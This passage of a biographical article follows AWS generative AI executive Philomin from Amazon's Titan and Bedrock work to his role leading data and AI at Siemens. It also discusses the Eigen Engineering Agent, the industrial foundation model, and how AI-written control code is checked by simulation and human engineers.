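Philomin told GeekWire that organisations should be transparent about their AI systems so that people can make informed choices about using them. Amazon disclosed little about Titan's training data. ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients* reported that the company did not specify which pictures it had used when it previewed the image generator in November 2023. Nine months later, PetaPixel's *Amazon Releases Second Version of its AI Image Generator With More Controls* (2024) repeated TechCrunch's complaint that Amazon was still vague. The service card lists licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data, which is too general for photographers to tell whether Amazon used their pictures.

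Amazon offered its customers legal protection instead. If someone sues a customer for copyright infringement over a picture that Titan made, AWS covers the claim without an upper limit. It also covers claims about the data used to train the model. AWS's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, exclude material that the customer supplies. A retailer is therefore covered if it types a plain description of a handbag, but may not be if it uploads a rival's photograph for Titan to imitate. The protection helps businesses, which would otherwise bear a risk they cannot assess, but it does not help the photographer.

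### Jobs and regulation

Philomin's view of AI's effect on work changed little between his two main interviews. In November 2023 he said that AI should take over tedious, repetitive tasks so that people could concentrate on critical thinking and creativity, and that people should keep checking what AI produces. In December 2024 he raised the question of whether generative AI replaces people and answered, "I strongly don't believe so." He said people would compete with other people who used AI, not with AI itself.

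As evidence, he cited Amazon's warehouses, where robots had taken over the lifting of heavy shelves, the workers had moved to other tasks, and Amazon had ended up hiring more people overall. The example shows that automation and hiring can go together in a company that is growing quickly, but not that they will in offices or in companies that aren't growing.

If AI takes over 30% of a ten-person team's work, seven people can handle the old workload. All ten keep their jobs only if the team finds about 43% more work to do, or if the employer has other work for three of them. Philomin's main point was that the remaining work would be more interesting, which doesn't affect this calculation.

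He also called an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, "a digital worker", and compared setting one up to hiring a new employee and teaching them the company's ways. He imagined supervisor agents coordinating teams of specialised ones. This description seems to conflict with his reassurance, because if agents work that way, it's hard to see why they would do only the boring parts of people's jobs.

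Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave employees a different forecast in a memo in June 2025, the month Philomin left. Jassy wrote that as Amazon adopted generative AI and agents, some existing jobs would need fewer people and other kinds of work would need more. He expected the company's corporate workforce to shrink, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg. Both men expected work to change and new kinds of jobs to appear, but they differed on whether the new jobs would make up for the old ones. On that point Jassy's forecast deserves more weight, at least for Amazon, because he could act on it and because Philomin gave his while promoting AWS's agents at a sales event.

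Philomin told reporters at re:Invent in 2024 that AI regulation was "absolutely needed", but that separate national rules with nothing in common would stifle innovation. He said AWS was encouraging regulators to talk to one another. When regulation came up in the GeekWire interview a year earlier, he talked about Amazon's own framework for responsible AI, which covers fairness, explainability, robustness and governance. Catastrophic risks from AI do not come up in either published interview.

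### Who built what, and what remains

According to CRN, Philomin's LinkedIn profile says that he helped "build Amazon Bedrock from the ground up". His biography says only that he helped create and lead it. Reuters reported that he helped lead generative AI work and product strategy and oversaw the Titan models. An Amazon spokesman told Reuters that other AWS vice presidents also worked on generative AI.

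Philomin shared the work with others, including Swami Sivasubramanian, his superior in his earlier AWS role, who presented Titan Image Generator on stage in 2023, and Sherry Marcus, who directed applied science in AWS's generative AI services organisation. Philomin can fairly be called one of Bedrock's leaders and main public representatives, but the public record doesn't identify a particular design decision as his.

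Amazon introduced the Nova family of models in December 2024. Philomin explained Nova to the press, including in an interview with Techstrong TV, but credit for the models belongs mainly to Rohit Prasad, then a senior vice president in charge of Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence. Boston University's *Rohit Prasad*, a profile of him as a member of its industry advisory board, credits him with creating and building them.

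Little of Titan is left. AWS ended Titan Text Large in October 2025, according to its *Model lifecycle*. By March 2026, AWS's *Overview of Amazon Titan models*, written for its European cloud, listed the image generator and two embedding models but no model that writes text. The embedding models turn text or pictures into lists of numbers so that search software can find similar items. AWS scheduled the image generator to end on 30 June 2026.

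In July 2026, eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* relayed a Business Insider report that Amazon was also cutting back several Nova models to concentrate on a new one. AWS had scheduled Nova Canvas, its newer image generator, for retirement that September. Amazon's documentation lists only Canvas and Titan's image generator as models whose watermarks its detector can recognise.

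Bedrock was still available in 2026, with models from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and others. AWS doesn't move customers to a new model automatically, so those who had built on Titan had to change their software before AWS retired the model they used. They could choose a replacement from the same service, which is a stronger argument for offering many companies' models than any Philomin gave in 2023.

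## Leaving Amazon and leading data and AI at Siemens, from 2025

Philomin left Amazon in June 2025. Reuters reported his departure later that month, a week after Andy Jassy's memo about AI and Amazon's workforce. According to the Reuters story, which BNN Bloomberg published as *Amazon loses an AWS generative AI boss as tech talent shuffle*, Philomin wrote in an email that he had gone to another company but didn't name it. Rajesh Sheth took over some of his duties. Sheth had been the vice president in charge of Elastic Block Store, AWS's service for renting virtual hard disks.

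On 30 June Siemens announced that it had hired him, as Reuters' *Siemens recruits artificial intelligence expert from Amazon* (2025) confirms.

Reuters presented the departure as part of a contest for AI talent, in which pay had risen sharply for some people and employers were using data analysis methods from sport to find candidates. In Forsdick's *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* (2026), Peter Koerte, Siemens's chief technology and strategy officer, said of hiring such experts, "You have to write a bigger check than you usually would in Europe." Siemens also hired Manu Parbhakar, a former AWS director, to lead its strategy and partnerships team in Silicon Valley.

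In August 2025, CRN's *8 Big AWS Executive Departures; VPs And Top Engineers Leave* included Philomin. The list is weak evidence of a wider problem with AI at AWS, because it also includes a finance chief for Latin America and the head of global data centres. The head of data centres had yet to announce a new job, and the other seven went to employers as different as Snowflake, Visa and a railway company. AWS's revenue had grown by 17% over the previous year.

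Philomin has not publicly explained why he left Amazon. His email to Reuters gave no reason, and his later statements are about what attracted him to Siemens. "AI's next revolution isn't just in bits—it's in atoms," he wrote in a LinkedIn post that CRN quoted.

### The job at Siemens

Philomin became executive vice president and head of data and AI on 1 July 2025, reporting to Koerte. The post was new, according to the German version of Siemens's announcement (2025). At AWS he had sold models to companies in every industry. Siemens makes factory controllers, trains, building equipment and engineering software, and it wanted to add AI to products its customers already used. He had some experience with factory products from managing Monitron and Lookout for Equipment at AWS.

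Siemens already had 35 AI applications when Philomin arrived, including the Industrial Copilot, an assistant for engineers. AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026), which ranked him 51st, credits him with overseeing the Copilot's development, but the product had won awards before he joined. Siemens was also using Bedrock. In March 2025 it announced that it was combining Building X, its building management software, with AWS services including Bedrock and Nova.

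His main new task was to lead the development of an industrial foundation model, Siemens's term for a foundation model built for engineering and factory data. This project was also under way before he joined. Siemens (2025) had announced it three months earlier, on 31 March, as a collaboration with Microsoft. Tali Segall heads the project, so Philomin is responsible for the model at a higher level.

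Siemens was still referring to Philomin by his title in June 2026, and in October Forsdick cited his appointment as an example of the company's hiring, without suggesting that he had left. In July 2026, as Siemens had announced, Koerte took on responsibility for Smart Infrastructure, one of the company's four core businesses, in addition to his existing roles.

### A model trained on engineering data

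A general language model learns mostly from text. Its training text may include many sentences about drilling a hole near the edge of a metal plate, but a design file contains the hole's exact position and diameter and the error the manufacturer will accept. Siemens wants its model to work directly with such files. *Industrial Foundation Models Are Transforming Engineering and Manufacturing* (Segall, 2025) lists computer-aided designs, schematics and live sensor readings among the data needed to train it. Siemens' *Teaching AI to speak the language of Engineering and Manufacturing* adds parts lists, quality inspections and toolpaths (the routes cutting tools follow through a piece of metal).

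In one planned use, an engineer opens the 3D design of a part. The model identifies the features a machine must cut, such as holes and slots, then recommends tools and toolpaths, with reasons. Today a specialist programmer does much of this by hand.

Koerte told Forsdick that large language models don't work in engineering and production because words are too imprecise. This is too broad, since much of the code that controls machines is text, and Siemens sells software that writes this code from instructions in ordinary language. His argument is stronger for physical dimensions, because a reader can understand a sentence with one wrong word, but a shaft 10.02 mm across will not slide into a hole of 10.00 mm.

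Mistakes are also more serious in a factory. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a controller carries out its instructions immediately. Segall warns of expensive stoppages and hazardous failures, and Mathias Oppelt of Siemens has also warned of physical harm. Me, Myself, and AI's *Industrial AI for the Physical World* (2026), a podcast interview with Koerte, covers the resulting need for near-perfect accuracy.

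Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose an AI system configures a production line with 100 settings and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that every setting is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per setting, that chance rises to about 90%, so about one line in ten would still have a fault.

Siemens needs other companies' data to train the model. In September 2025 it formed an alliance with machine-tool makers, including Trumpf, Grob, Chiron and Heller, and a laboratory at RWTH Aachen University. The members exchange anonymised machine data, which Siemens planned to use first to generate the programs that control where machine tools move and cut (Siemens, 2025).

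Koerte said that companies that share data get access to the model and can ask for new uses. They keep ownership of the data, and Siemens uses it only for training. This protects the files, but a competitor could still benefit from what the model learned from them. At AWS, Philomin had suggested that companies stand out by adapting a model privately with their own data. A manufacturer whose best data improves a shared model may lose some of that advantage, so it has a reason to hold that data back.

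By October 2026, 18 months after the announcement, the model was still in development. Koerte said it could shorten engineering cycles by up to 40%, which would turn a ten-month project into a six-month one. Siemens will need results from customers to support that forecast.

### How control code gets checked

Siemens already sells a different product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes code for programmable logic controllers. These are small industrial computers that read sensors and switch motors, valves and other equipment on and off. The agent works inside TIA Portal, the Siemens software that engineers use to program these controllers.

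An engineer might ask for code to move a box along a conveyor belt and start a press when the box is underneath. The agent looks through the project for the existing code and the names of the relevant devices. It then writes the code, creates test routines and fixes any errors that stop the code from compiling, as Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* explains. The engineer reviews the result.

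Code can compile and still be wrong. Say the belt moves at 0.5 metres a second and the press is 0.8 metres beyond the sensor that detects the box, so the box takes 1.6 seconds to get there. If the agent sets a delay of 1.2 seconds, the press comes down when the box is still 20 centimetres short. A compiler will accept either number, because both are valid code. A test may also miss the mistake if the agent based the test on the same wrong distance.

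A simulation can catch an error in code if it was built separately from that code. At the Automate trade show in 2026, Annemarie Breu of Siemens described such a check for AI suggestions on their way to the control layer, the software that directly runs the machines. According to OEM Magazine's *Siemens*, the simulation uses mathematics, physics and chemistry to calculate a few steps ahead, then accepts or rejects the suggestion. She compared it to emergency-stop circuits, which use two independent channels so that one broken wire can't disable them.

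The comparison is good, but it also shows what could go wrong. In the conveyor example, the simulation rejects a delay of 1.2 seconds and accepts 1.6. If the real belt is worn and moves at only 0.4 metres a second, the box will be 16 centimetres short after 1.6 seconds. The code and the simulation would both be wrong because they rely on the same outdated speed, so somebody still has to measure the belt's speed.

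Siemens leaves that responsibility with its customers' engineers, who "remain fully responsible for validation and optimization", according to the company's *Automation made easy with AI-assisted engineering*. This is sensible as long as employers give engineers enough time to check the code. If a company uses the agent to produce five times as much code with the same staff, each engineer has five times as much to review.

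### What Siemens had delivered by December 2026

| Project | Latest reported state |
|---|---|
| Eigen Engineering Agent | On sale since April 2026 |
| Industrial foundation model | In development, October 2026 |
| Industrial AI operating system, with NVIDIA | In development, October 2026 |
| Robots that unpack component reels | In development, November 2026 |

The Eigen Engineering Agent is the clearest result so far. Siemens launched it on 20 April 2026 as part of a €1 billion investment in industrial AI and made it available to the more than 600,000 users of TIA Portal (Siemens, 2026). Siemens has not said how many of them subscribe. More than 100 companies in 19 countries had already tried the agent in pilot projects.

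The company reports that the agent works two to five times faster than people doing the same tasks by hand and makes engineering up to 50% more efficient. Both claims can be true if the agent does only part of the job. For example, if it takes over tasks that fill 60% of an engineer's week and does them five times faster, the week's work shrinks by 48%.

Siemens also claims up to 80% higher "solution quality", but didn't define quality in the launch announcement. Two months later, Siemens (2026) dropped "up to" and reported an 80% improvement. The number of companies and countries was the same as in April, so the stronger wording doesn't seem to reflect wider use.

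One of the pilot customers was CASMT, a Chinese company that builds production lines for electric-vehicle parts. CASMT and Siemens engineers used the agent to build a small demonstration version of a line for electromechanical brakes, condensing the work of 30 to 50 stations into one machine. The first version took less than two months, followed by a few weeks of redesign. The project shows that the agent can contribute to a complex machine, but Siemens doesn't report how long the team would have needed without it, so the time saved is unclear.

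Koerte spoke for the company at the launch. On 17 June 2026, Siemens announced two additions to the agent. One turns a plain-language description of a machine into a complete project that follows Siemens's standards. The other reads electrical designs and transfers the devices in them to the control software, a job that engineers otherwise do by retyping lists. "Engineering teams lose time between electrical design and software," Philomin said in the announcement.

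When the agent finds a mismatch between the design and the software, it either resolves it or flags it for the engineer. Flagging is safer. If a drawing shows motor M3 where the control software has M4, the difference may be a typing error or there may be two different motors, and a wrong guess could start the wrong one.

The work with NVIDIA, the American chip company, is less advanced. The companies were partners before Philomin joined Siemens. In October 2025, Siemens demonstrated software, still in development, for designing digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of factories (Siemens, 2025). The companies are also building what Siemens calls an "Industrial AI operating system". In April 2026, Siemens announced a test of physical AI with NVIDIA and the robotics company Humanoid, using Humanoid's HMND 01 robot in industrial operations (Siemens, 2026).

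In late November, Daws (2026) reported in *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels* that Siemens was developing robots to unpack factory deliveries and AI agents to schedule production, with digital twins checking each schedule before its release. Unpacking is hard to automate because bags and their contents change shape as they are handled, so the robot must keep adjusting its grip. Machine Design's *Flexible Robots, Messy Worlds* reports that Siemens is concentrating on a few narrow tasks instead of general-purpose robots, and that even this takes a great deal of labour.

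### Safety and human control

When Siemens hired Philomin, it promised a foundation model that would be "safe, secure, reliable, and trustworthy". In his own statement he wrote of "machines, factories, and infrastructure that sense, reason, and act". He didn't discuss which actions should need a person's approval in that statement, in his LinkedIn post, or in his comments on the Eigen agent. In June 2026 he said the agent would let engineers "focus more on the work that matters", much the same case he had made for generative AI at AWS.

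His colleagues have been more specific. A Siemens blog describes agents that work within a single engineering tool, act at the user's direction and always keep a person involved. In Breu's design for factories, only one AI system at a time may send changes to the machines, and the software presents its decisions to a human operator.

An operator can't approve every decision on a fast production line. At the same event, Procter & Gamble said that a weld on a spray nozzle takes five milliseconds, and that an AI system on a computer beside the controller detects a bad nozzle as soon as the data show it. At that speed, people have to decide in advance what the software may do, and the simulation or safety rule has to stop anything else.
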